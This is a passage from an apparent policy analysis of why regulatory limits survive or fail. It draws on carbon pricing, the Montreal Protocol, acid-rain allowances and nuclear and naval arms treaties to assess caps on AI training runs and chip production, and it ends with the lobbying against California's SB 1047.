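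Poland, Italy and other governments asked that month for a delay until at least 2030. They did not get it, but EU leaders told the Commission to reassess the market's effects and safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders push for faster reforms amid energy crisis and Ukraine war* (2026). In late 2026, industry was still paying while it negotiated for easier terms, and nobody had yet bought an allowance for household fuel.

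### Australia's fight over household bills

Australia's carbon price shows that people can believe they are paying for a law that charges someone else. From July 2012, about 350 companies and public bodies had to pay A$23 for each tonne they emitted. Households owed nothing directly, but the opposition leader, Tony Abbott, campaigned against the price as a cost-of-living issue and promised to abolish it.

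The government had compensated almost everyone. The Treasury expected the carbon price to cost the average household A$9.90 a week and the accompanying tax cuts and benefit increases to return A$10.10. Manufacturers that competed with foreign firms received most of their permits free, and the dirtiest coal power stations got cash and permits. But the tax cuts were hard to distinguish from ordinary pay, while the higher cost of electricity appeared on a separate bill.

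Electricity had also become much more expensive before the carbon price began, mostly because companies had spent heavily on their networks. The carbon price then added roughly 10% to household power bills. Voters whose bills had been rising for five years could easily blame the new policy for the whole increase, so it seemed to cost them more than it did.

Abbott won the election of September 2013, and Parliament repealed the carbon price in July 2014, two years after it took effect. Household bills were one reason. Another was that Prime Minister Julia Gillard had promised before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax, and her minority government then introduced a carbon price with the support of the Greens. Large industrial companies also campaigned against it, so concentrated and diffuse payers were on the same side. The companies' campaign would have been weaker if they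 had talked only about their own profits.

Australia's Safeguard Mechanism has set emissions baselines for around 200 large industrial sites since 2016. The same side of politics that repealed the carbon price created it. Sites pay only when they exceed their baselines. The scheme attracted far less public anger than the carbon price, but at first it restricted almost nobody. Its survival has been better evidence that such limits can last since 2023, when a Labor government made the baselines fall each year.

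Developers could use Abbott's strategy against a run cap, and chipmakers could use it against a production limit. Warnings of higher prices would be more accurate for a production limit, but the likely cost per user is small. The earlier estimate of $7.50 a year is far below the A$9.90 a week that Australian households expected to pay. It would also be harder to blame a law for tighter limits on free use than for a higher bill.

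### A speed limit that drivers ignored

The American speed limit of 55 miles an hour noticeably slowed almost every driver and still lasted 21 years. Arab oil producers had stopped shipments to the United States in October 1973, and drivers were queuing for petrol. In January 1974, President Richard Nixon signed a law that withheld federal highway money from any state with a higher limit. All the states complied within months. A 100-mile journey that took 86 minutes at 70 miles an hour took 109 at the new limit.

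Wilson thought that a crisis could help a reformer overcome a few organised opponents. Here, a crisis persuaded millions of people to accept the inconvenience of a lower speed limit. The oil embargo ended in March 1974, but the limit gained a second justification when road deaths fell from about 54,000 in 1973 to about 45,000 in 1974. People were also driving less, so the limit explained only part of the fall. Safety groups and insurers nevertheless had a reason to defend it, and Congress made it permanent a year after it began. The same law allowed heavier trucks, which helped hauliers, the best organised of the groups that the limit burdened.

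The limit failed in practice long before its repeal. By the 1980s, most drivers on many rural highways were exceeding it, and Montana fined daytime speeders only $5, officially for wasting fuel. Congress allowed 65 miles an hour on rural interstate highways in 1987 and abolished the national limit in 1995, after Republicans had won control of both chambers. Drivers did not need a lobby to resist the limit because they could simply exceed it, and state police officers, who lived among them, often did not stop them.

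Even if it became unpopular, a limit on chip production would be less vulnerable to mass disobedience than the speed limit was. Ordinary users cannot make advanced AI chips at home, so enforcement would depend on a few factories.

### How DuPont came to support a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs were rising into the stratosphere and could destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont held nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, so it had far more at stake than any user of spray cans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont moved from opposing limits to wanting them.

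DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant danger. Meanwhile, it asked for a delay of two or three years and warned that industries connected to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Consumers acted sooner, and in 1975 the household products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans. Other large companies followed, and federal agencies then phased out most of the remaining use in sprays. This left American CFC makers with too many factories, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation.

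When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped found an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. DuPont's scientists had already identified several replacement chemicals, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs remained legal. New scientific reports predicted less damage to the ozone layer than earlier ones had, and the Reagan administration had little interest in regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research into substitutes.

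British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. The next year, DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone, and company officials thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted. In September 1986, the Alliance and then DuPont announced that they would support international limits.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In March 1988, DuPont called for a complete phase-out, while European producers continued to resist. *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection* (Grey, 2017) describes DuPont as an opponent of regulation until that announcement, whereas Maxwell and Briscoe place the turning point in 1986, when the company accepted a limit but not yet a ban. Governments adopted a full phase-out in 1990 and brought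 the deadline forward in 1992. The treaty now also restricts some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs.

The limits created a market for CFC substitutes that DuPont could not have created alone. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, with higher profit margins and fewer competitors. Buyers were unlikely to resist, because the chemical was only a small part of the price of a refrigerator. The American government also gave existing CFC makers free production quotas in proportion to their 1986 output. Congress then taxed CFCs, partly to recover the extra profit that the makers would earn from scarcity.

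DuPont said it had followed the science. Profit alone cannot explain the timing, since CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s and DuPont did not change its position until after the discovery of the ozone hole. Maxwell and Briscoe give weight to the company's interests, public alarm and the threat that the United States would regulate CFCs without other countries. All three were present in 1986, so this case alone cannot show how much each contributed.

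The Montreal limits resemble a cap on chip production more than a cap on training runs, because they restricted a few manufacturers whose product went to many users. Nvidia could also earn more per unit under a mild production limit. But DuPont had a replacement to sell in large quantities after the ban, whereas Nvidia under a strict limit would have only higher prices on a shrinking number of chips.

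### Free allowances for power plants

American coal-fired power plants released sulphur dioxide, which caused acid rain in the north-eastern states and Canada. Bills to limit the emissions failed throughout the 1980s. Midwestern power companies and coal miners opposed them, as did the Reagan administration and Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, who represented West Virginia, a coal state.

George H. W. Bush became president in 1989 after promising action on acid rain, and George Mitchell of Maine, an affected state, succeeded Byrd as majority leader. Congress then passed the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 by large majorities in both parties. This sequence fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the administration's position matters more than money.

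The law began with 110 of the dirtiest plants in 1995 and covered almost all large fossil-fuel plants from 2000. Its final cap of about 9 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year was roughly half of what power plants had emitted in 1980. Each plant received free allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, based on its average fuel use in 1985–87. In the first phase, the basic rate was 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel burned. A plant that had burned 10 trillion Btu a year therefore received 12,500 allowances (25 million pounds). If it had been emitting 20,000 tons, it had to cut 7,500 tons or buy allowances from a plant that could cut more cheaply. In the second phase, the rate fell to 1.2 pounds, so the same plant received only 6,000 allowances.

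Free allocation gave legislators something to bargain with. Plants that installed equipment to clean their exhaust gases could get extra allowances in the first phase, and so could plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio. In the second phase, more allowances for one plant generally meant fewer for others, so most of the bargaining affected who received them rather than how much pollution the country allowed. Coal miners did less well. Byrd's plan to compensate them failed in the Senate by one vote, and Congress adopted a smaller programme for workers who lost their jobs.

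The limit also cost less than the industry had feared. Deregulation had reduced railway freight rates, so many plants could switch to low-sulphur coal from Wyoming. Households might have paid slightly more for electricity, but no new charge appeared on their bills. Power plants emitted about 16 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990 and about 5 million in 2010. They now emit less than 1 million, because gas has replaced much of the coal and later rules are stricter. The original cap remains in law but no longer restricts anyone. Sulphur dioxide regulation still passes the test of durability, because stronger limits took the cap's place.

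### When the regulated gain

The political scientists Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, explain cases like these with a general argument that environmental rules work best when they bring tangible benefits to the firms they regulate. In a Stiglerian situation, the regulated firms benefit and the costs are widely dispersed. The rule tends to be stable because the firms lobby for it. In an Olsonian situation, which matches Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, opposition from the few firms that pay makes the rule unstable. Governments can compensate firms in an Olsonian situation to give them the incentives of a Stiglerian one.

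CFC limits initially fit Olson's account, in which a few producers face large costs and organise against a rule. They moved closer to Stigler's account, in which producers benefit from regulation and seek it, once DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. The sulphur dioxide programme came close to the same result by giving polluters free allowances. In both cases, consumers paid part of the cost through higher prices, which few of them noticed.

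Grey's model gives another reason why one firm might want a rule that its rivals oppose. Two identical polluters each decide whether to pay for a clean technology. The government then sets a tax on emissions, and both firms lobby over it. Under some conditions, only one firm invests, and it then lobbies for a high tax, which takes customers from its rival. That firm invests only because it expects to influence the tax, and the government could not act without its support. The clean firm gains less if higher prices shrink the whole market. CFC substitutes fit the model well, since few people would go without a refrigerator because its coolant became more expensive.

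Compensation has not always been necessary to keep a carbon limit in place, or sufficient to pass one. European power companies lost most of their free allowances in 2013, and the EU's Emissions Trading System survived, perhaps because the companies could still pass the cost on to customers. In 2009, the US House of Representatives passed a carbon trading bill that would have given away most of its allowances in the early years, but the Senate never voted on it.

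Households have also proved harder to compensate than companies. A power company can calculate what an allowance is worth and subtract it from the cost of compliance. Many Canadian and Australian families received about as much as they paid, but to see that they had been compensated, they had to connect a bank deposit or a tax cut with a price they resented.

Free permits suit a chip stock limit better than a strict run cap. A regulator can give production quotas to chipmakers or ownership rights to companies that already hold chips, much as the EPA gave quotas to CFC makers. Bornstein and Bedi have proposed free, tradeable allowances for the compute that companies use to serve customers, though not for training. Under a strict run cap, a regulator cannot give developers permits for larger runs, because the cap would no longer be strict. The regulator would have to reward them in another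 way, for example by letting them keep selling models that exceed the cap.

### What the cases can and cannot separate

The table compares the eight measures. "Visible" means that a household could easily see the cost and connect it with the policy.

| Measure | Legal payers | Cost to households | Compensation | In force | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian fuel charge | Fuel producers and importers | Visible | Household rebates | 2019–2025 | Ended |
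| Canadian industrial price | Large emitters | Hardly visible | Payment only above a standard | Since 2019 | In force on easier terms |
| EU industrial market | About 10,000 installations in 2025 | Mostly hidden in other prices | Free allowances, now mainly for industry | Since 2005 | In force, with a proposal to relax it |
| EU fuel market (ETS2) | About 11,400 fuel suppliers | Likely to be visible | Fund for vulnerable groups | Not yet | Due in 2028 after a delay |
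| Australian carbon price | About 350 emitters | Visible, and probably exaggerated | Tax cuts, benefits and free permits | 2012–2014 | Repealed |
| Montreal Protocol | CFC makers, through national rules | Hardly visible | Profitable substitutes and free quotas | Since 1989 | In force and broader |
| US sulphur dioxide cap | Power plants | Hardly visible | Free allowances | Since 1995 | In law, but later rules are stricter |
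| US 55 mph limit | Drivers | Visible | Heavier loads for hauliers | 1974–1995 | Repealed |

Whether a measure failed or survived was more closely tied to how visible its costs were to households than to how many parties were legally required to pay. In several of the measures that ran into trouble, the legal payers were fuel suppliers or a few hundred emitters. Peltzman's theory, in which voters punish a government for higher prices without joining any organisation, explains this pattern better than Olson's, in which the many small losers stay silent.

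However, these eight cases cannot establish a rule, because they were chosen partly for being well known. The Montreal Protocol is famous for its success and Australia's carbon price for its bitter defeat. Both kinds of limit have cases that fit the pattern less well. Sweden has taxed the carbon in household fuel since 1991, and British Columbia did so from 2008 to 2025, so a visible, diffuse cost can last for decades. Canada's abandoned cap on oil and gas emissions, one of the closest parallels to a strict run cap, would not appear in a list of enacted laws.

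Party politics explains some of the outcomes. New majorities repealed the Australian carbon price and the American speed limit, which their parties had come to oppose. The sulphur dioxide cap began with support from both parties and outlasted several changes of government. But Canada's Liberals abolished their own fuel charge, and European governments of different parties have taken the same side over ETS2. High energy prices also make every carbon price harder to defend, whoever is in power, and make a small new charge seem larger.

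The availability of substitutes is a rival explanation that is harder to dismiss. DuPont had alternatives to CFCs, and power plants could buy cleaner coal, so these limits became cheaper to obey. A family with a gas boiler and a petrol car could not replace both when the carbon price rose. Carbon prices may therefore have failed because households had few affordable ways to avoid the cost, rather than because the cost was visible. European steel and cement help to separate the effect of compensation from that of substitutes, since clean methods are still expensive in both industries. Free allowances have kept both industries in the carbon market for two decades, but the EU keeps postponing the date for ending them.

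Under a run cap, developers could substitute better training methods for large runs, which would reduce their losses and perhaps their opposition. But while DuPont's new chemicals did much less damage to the ozone layer than the ones they replaced, a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if it took less compute to train.

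## Arms control: limits on tests and limits on stockpiles

Arms control is a closer parallel to limits on AI compute than pollution control is, because governments and their suppliers want weapons. Pollution is a by-product, and a company that can avoid it cheaply loses little by doing so. Arms control also limits both tests and stockpiles. A cap on the size of each nuclear test lets a laboratory keep its staff and equipment but forbids its largest experiments, as a run cap would. A ceiling on the battleships or warheads a country may hold resembles a limit on its stock of chips.

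### Two test limits that let the work continue

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public. According to *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr 2010), a collection of declassified documents, Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy had also hoped to ban underground tests but could not agree with Moscow on how to verify a ban.

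The domestic burden fell mainly on the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore designed the country's nuclear weapons, and Sandia did much of the engineering. The laboratories could move their tests underground, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed forces, supported the treaty only if the government kept up an active test programme, maintained the laboratories, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests, and improved its monitoring of other countries. These conditions protected the laboratories, and the government's promises to meet them helped win the Senate's consent. The United States carried out most of its more than 1,000 tests after the treaty, which is still in force.

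The closest match to a run cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits each underground test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. American officials had considered a threshold in the 1960s, but the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the laboratories, objected that it would seriously restrict testing. By 1974 President Nixon wanted an agreement to sign at a summit in Moscow, and Burr describes the resulting negotiations as hasty.

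The 150-kiloton cap they chose was generous. Four years later, the Joint Chiefs and the energy department told a White House meeting that explosions of three to five kilotons would be enough to solve problems with existing weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*. The cap was at least 30 times as high. Designers of new weapons wanted larger tests, but they could learn a great deal without exceeding the cap.

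The United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990 (Medalia 2009, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). Both governments had said in 1976 that they would observe the limit, though American officials accused the Soviet Union of breaking it in 1980. The treaty remains in force and has been only a small burden on the laboratories. Peltzman's model predicts this sort of compromise, and a run cap set well above what developers needed for most of their research could last for the same reason.

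### How the laboratories weakened a full ban

President Jimmy Carter wanted a permanent ban on all nuclear tests. This would have ended the work that supported careers and budgets at the laboratories, and their directors said they could not remain confident in the country's weapons without testing. At a White House meeting in May 1978, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs cited the directors' opinion as a reason to oppose the treaty. He conceded that they had been commenting on a permanent ban, and the participants agreed to ask them about a temporary one.

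Carter then settled on a five-year treaty. The directors, the Joint Chiefs and the energy secretary, James Schlesinger, complained that Carter had left them out of the decision. They got the term cut to three years and won permission for small nuclear experiments, according to Burr.

Officials were open about the laboratories' interest in keeping their staff. Schlesinger (1978), in *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to the President’s Assistant*, preferred a three-year ban because it would delay the loss of weapons designers. Even then, he wrote, good people would be hard to keep unless the government showed that it meant to resume testing and provided the money to do so. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, favoured announcing that tests would restart when the treaty expired. Anyone who wanted to extend the ban would then have to make the case for it, and the laboratories could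 reassure their staff.

Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos at the time, later claimed much more. In an interview around 1981 in Mulkin's *The View from San Diego*, after he had left to run a reactor company, he said that he and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, had spent almost two hours with Carter and "turned Carter around". The documents support only part of this. In September 1978, after the weaker terms had been proposed, Carter was still inclined to go ahead with a three-year treaty. The laboratories had helped to shorten and loosen the treaty, but it failed because relations with Moscow deteriorated, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended any real chance of agreement.

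They did not need much money to do this. They were the government's main authority on whether its weapons would work, and a president who overruled them would have had to defend that decision in the Senate. Some retired weapons scientists told Carter that testing was unnecessary, but they were no longer responsible for the stockpile. Agnew thought officials trusted people at the national laboratories because those people had nothing to gain personally, and he found that officials trusted him less once he worked in industry. AI developers would have the same technical authority in a dispute over a run cap, but everyone would know they had profits at stake.

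### What the laboratories were promised

Congress imposed a nine-month halt to nuclear testing in 1992, and President Bill Clinton extended it. According to the Department of Energy (2017), Congress also created the Stockpile Stewardship Program to maintain the weapons without exploding any. In 1978 Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, had suggested a programme based partly on computer simulation, but the laboratories had more reason to want one once they could no longer test.

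Victor Reis, the energy official who led the planning, describes the result in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016). Each laboratory would get a major new project and its own supercomputer. Livermore's project was a giant laser for fusion experiments, Los Alamos's was a machine that takes X-ray images of imploding mock weapons, and Sandia's was a microsystems and engineering complex. The planners put the cost at $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing programme had cost. In August 1995 Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, citing the laboratory directors' assurance that stewardship could replace testing.

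Critics thought the government was buying the laboratories' consent. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade* called the programme a "political payoff" and argued that basic maintenance would cost far less. The budget for nuclear weapons work had fallen to $3.2 billion in 1995, and the department was requesting $4.53 billion for 2000. The critics put the Cold War average for similar work at about $4 billion in 1999 dollars. Reis and his critics roughly agree on the cost but disagree about whether the weapons needed all this research. On either account, the laboratories kept their income after they gave up testing.

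The laboratories also kept some control over the ban. Clinton promised that he would be prepared to leave the treaty and resume testing if the defence and energy secretaries, advised by the laboratory directors and others, could no longer certify a vital weapon as safe and reliable. A cap on training runs with a similar clause would let developers advise the government on when to lift it.

Despite all this, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Clinton signed it in 1996, and by early 1998 the laboratory directors supported it, according to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*. But Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, would not hold hearings until the administration had submitted two unrelated agreements. When Republican leaders finally allowed a vote in October 1999, the treaty got 48 votes in favour and 51 against,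 short of the 67 it needed.

The directors' support was qualified. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* (1999) reports that they warned senators of "uncharted waters" before confirming that they backed the treaty if Congress fully funded stewardship. Their doubts gave opponents an argument, but the roll call suggests that party mattered more than local jobs. The laboratories' main sites and the test site were in New Mexico, California and Nevada. Those states' five Democratic senators voted for the treaty, and their one Republican senator voted against it. Only four Republican senators in total voted in favour.

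The laboratories kept their programme after the treaty failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016) puts spending on weapons activities at $8.8 billion in 2016, unadjusted for inflation. The voluntary halt to testing also continued, and by 2025 it had lasted more than 30 years. Compensation seems to have made it easier for the laboratories to do without testing, even though it was not enough to secure a two-thirds majority for a permanent ban.

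### Battleships, cruisers and William Shearer

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships that five countries could own. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start a new one for ten years, and no battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. American yards stopped work on eleven large warships they had already begun. Shipbuilders and naval officers bore most of the domestic losses, while taxpayers saved money. The Senate approved the treaty with one vote against.

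The treaty limited the size of each cruiser, a warship smaller and faster than a battleship, but not the number of cruisers. The navies therefore built many cruisers just under the 10,000-ton limit. A developer facing a cap on compute per training run might similarly train one model after another just below the cap. President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to close this gap in the treaty.

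Three American shipbuilding companies paid William Shearer, a campaigner for a larger navy, to attend the conference as their observer. The arrangement became public in 1929 because he sued them for $257,655 in unpaid fees. Time's *National Affairs* reported that he claimed to have spent a six-figure sum to "break up" the conference and to have received $25,000 so far. Clinton Bardo, who ran one of the shipyards, told a Senate inquiry that the companies had paid Shearer about $46,750, according to *Shipbuilding Firms*, a report in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past. Bardo insisted that nobody had authorised Shearer to join the fight over cruisers. Charles Schwab, the chairman of Bethlehem Steel, called hiring him most unwise and said he had learned of it only months later, according to *Big Navy Propaganda*, also in Papers Past.

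Shearer tried to influence the talks. Viscount Bridgeman, the British minister for the navy in 1927, accused him of misrepresenting British aims to stir up ill feeling, as Papers Past's *Against Britain* reported. It is less clear whether he changed the result. He made his boast in support of a claim for money and did not repeat it under oath, according to Papers Past's *Naval Propagandist*. The governments also already seriously disagreed. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific.

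The next conference helps separate the two explanations. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on totals for cruisers. American shipbuilders had as much reason to oppose limits as in 1927, but Britain had by then reduced its demand from 70 cruisers to 50. The scandal may also have weakened the companies. President Herbert Hoover publicly condemned naval contractors who used secret propaganda against arms limits, and said he would not let them interfere with the new negotiations.

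Bardo testified that the shipbuilding industry had spent $143,000 to promote the Merchant Marine Act of 1928, which subsidised commercial shipping. That was about three times what the companies had paid Shearer. The subsidy was client politics in Wilson's terms, and lobbying for it was probably a safer investment than campaigning against a treaty that had the president's support.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which therefore expired at the end of 1936. It wanted equality with Britain and the United States and was expanding in China. Domestic opposition mattered here too. Japanese naval officers who resented the limits had pushed aside colleagues who supported them. Like American shipbuilders, these officers lost out under the treaty, but the officers were inside the government.

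### From frozen launchers to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons in 1969. Their first agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile. A limit on the number of AI chips would have the same weakness if newer chips were faster. Counting H100-equivalents instead of chips would avoid this weakness.

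The US Senate never approved SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, but both countries largely kept to its limits until President Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986. START, signed in 1991, cut the two arsenals and was in force from 1994 to 2009. New START took effect in 2011 and allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but it did not limit warheads in storage.

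Missile manufacturers and the towns around missile bases stood to lose from these ceilings, and senators from states with bases defended their interests. New START required little sacrifice from either group. It allowed both countries to replace old missiles with new ones, and when the Obama administration asked the Senate to approve the treaty, it planned to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the laboratories and weapons plants. Companies that sell replacement weapons can accept a fixed ceiling, but Nvidia would find a limit that allowed only replacements much harder to accept.

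These groups had little to do with New START's end. The treaty ran for ten years and allowed one five-year extension, which the United States and Russia agreed to in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but both countries promised to respect the caps, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Inspections did not resume. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that American officials concluded Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit slightly at times in 2024, but not on a large scale.

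In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the New START limits for another year if the United States did too. President Donald Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, but in January he said, "If it expires, it expires," according to NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear risks. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 without an American answer to the offer (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump then called it badly negotiated and said it was being "grossly violated", DW (2026) reported. He wanted a new treaty instead.

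New START expired, so nobody had to repeal it. The status quo usually favors keeping an existing limit, but an expiry date makes ending it the default, as Harold Brown had seen in 1978. If a compute limit ended automatically after five years, its supporters would have to win approval for it again.

### Domestic lobbies and rival states

| Limit | Main domestic payers in the US | How organised | How long it held | Why it ended or failed |
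|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Weapons laboratories, at modest cost | Very well, inside government | Since 1963 | Still in force |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Weapons laboratories, at modest cost | Very well, inside government | Observed from 1976, ratified in 1990 | Still in force |
| Comprehensive ban | Weapons laboratories, later compensated | Very well, inside government | Never in force, but a voluntary halt began in 1992 | Senate Republicans rejected it |
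| Washington Naval Treaty | Shipbuilders and the navy | A few large firms and a public service | 1923–1936 | Japan withdrew |
| New START | Missile makers and areas with bases | Well, with allies in Congress | 2011–2026 | It expired during a conflict over Ukraine |

Organised groups that stood to lose from the limits mostly influenced their terms. They helped to keep underground tests legal in 1963 and to shorten Carter's treaty, and they obtained a large research programme in the 1990s. No American group of this kind got a limit in the table repealed after it took effect. Two of those limits ended after relations between the main powers had broken down, and the vote in the most important domestic defeat, in 1999, followed party lines.

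Lobbying and rivalry are hard to separate completely, because a lobby can use a foreign threat as its argument. Shearer encouraged suspicion of Britain, and the laboratories could point to the Soviet arsenal. AI developers could likewise argue that a run cap would let China overtake the United States. Their argument would be strongest against a cap that bound only American companies. Under a joint treaty such as MIRI's draft, its strength would depend on whether each country could check the other's compliance.

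### Where the parallel fails

Limits on stockpiles and limits on tests both put their domestic costs on small, well-organised groups, while the wider public gained. Governments buy nuclear weapons and warships, so a ceiling on them usually saves taxpayers money and raises no household bills. But private companies buy most AI chips, and businesses, hospitals and more than a billion individual users depend on them. The arms treaties therefore cannot show whether a limit with diffuse costs lasts.

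A government can also compensate its own laboratories fairly easily, because it already pays for them. The stewardship programme cost about $4.5 billion a year. By the figures given earlier, the five leading AI developers may spend as much as $44 billion a year on final training runs. Replacing that work with subsidised research of equal value could therefore cost nearly ten times as much as the stewardship programme, before adjusting for inflation. The developers' investors would also expect profits, so a government could not simply offer the developers the same deal as the laboratories.

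A training run produces the model itself, whereas a nuclear test checks a weapon that designers have already built. American officials recognised in the 1960s that a country could build and store bombs without testing them. A strict cap on training runs would therefore limit models more directly than a test ban limits bombs, and AI developers would have more reason to fight it than the weapons laboratories had to fight the 150-kiloton limit on tests.

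## Laws that depend on the size of a training run

The 1974 treaty banned nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Since 2023 governments have set similar thresholds for AI training runs, but in every law so far the thresholds only determine which developers have to report, publish or test. The table lists the main measures that include a FLOP threshold.

| Measure | Who or what it covers | Main duties | Outcome |
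|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | Runs above 10^26 FLOP | Report plans, security measures and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Models above 10^25 FLOP, by presumption | Test models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Safety plan, audits, means of shutdown, liability | Vetoed |
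| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety plans, report incidents | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Register, publish safety plans, report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 2938 (2025) | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Take part in federal testing | Not enacted |
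| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Models at or above 10^25 FLOP | Stop development, later seek approval | In committee |

### The first two thresholds

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president demand information from companies. Developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, how they protected the resulting models from theft, and what their safety tests had found. Owners of clusters rated above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s, had to report them.

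Almost no company had anything to report under Biden's order. The first publicly known model above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, a month after President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Republicans had promised to reverse it, as The Nation (2024) noted during the election campaign, and some of them objected that Biden was using a wartime power to regulate software. The order cost the covered companies so little that their opposition can't explain why Trump revoked it. No company had built anything that depended on the order, so none had a reason to defend it.

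The EU's threshold was more contested. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted binding duties for all foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products. After lobbying by the French start-up Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, France, Germany and Italy proposed voluntary codes of conduct instead. The final act requires some paperwork from all developers of these models and reserves the heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but developers can contest this, and the European Commission can designate smaller models or change the figure.

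Mistral's lobbying helped narrow the law to the largest models, and Mistral has since trained one that probably exceeds the threshold. The duties have applied since August 2025, so legislators did impose a concentrated cost, though a modest one.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the most demanding of the state bills, in February 2024. It is the best test so far of how Olson's theory applies to AI. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut down the models they controlled. They would also have had to take reasonable care that a model did not contribute to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage.

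A company that modified someone else's covered model would have become responsible for the result only if it spent $10 million or more, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Below that amount, the original developer would have remained responsible.

Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, mostly as Anthropic had suggested. He dropped a planned state agency, criminal penalties for lying to it, and the state's power to seek damages from careless developers before any harm had occurred. Before harm occurred, the state could now only ask a court to order a company to comply. Legislators passed the bill "overwhelmingly" (Michigan Public, 2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

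### Why companies outside the bill fought it

Opposition to SB 1047 extended well beyond the few developers above the threshold, although on a simple reading of Olson they should have paid for the campaign while everyone else stayed out of it. Those developers did lobby. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against the bill directly or members of a trade group that was. Fortune (2024) reported that the opposition also included venture capitalists, start-ups and open-source organisations, along with well-known researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. Nearly all of the companies in this wider group had training costs far below $100 million.

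Investors had the clearest financial motive. Transformer noted that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, both owned stakes in OpenAI. They also owned parts of many small companies. This changes Olson's arithmetic, because a venture capital firm can act for companies that are too scattered to organize themselves. If a bill would reduce the value of 300 start-ups by $1 million each, and a campaign against it would cost $5 million, no single start-up would pay for the campaign. But an investor that owned a tenth of each start-up would lose $30 million under the bill, so it would gain from funding the whole campaign if that raised the chance of victory by at least 17 percentage points.

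Y Combinator also had the advantage that founders already depended on it for money, advice and introductions. These are selective incentives in Olson's sense, and they made signatures easy to gather. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, which the education company DeepLearning.AI published after the veto, thanks Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, for organising the firm against the bill. It also credits Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz with organising "significant community efforts".

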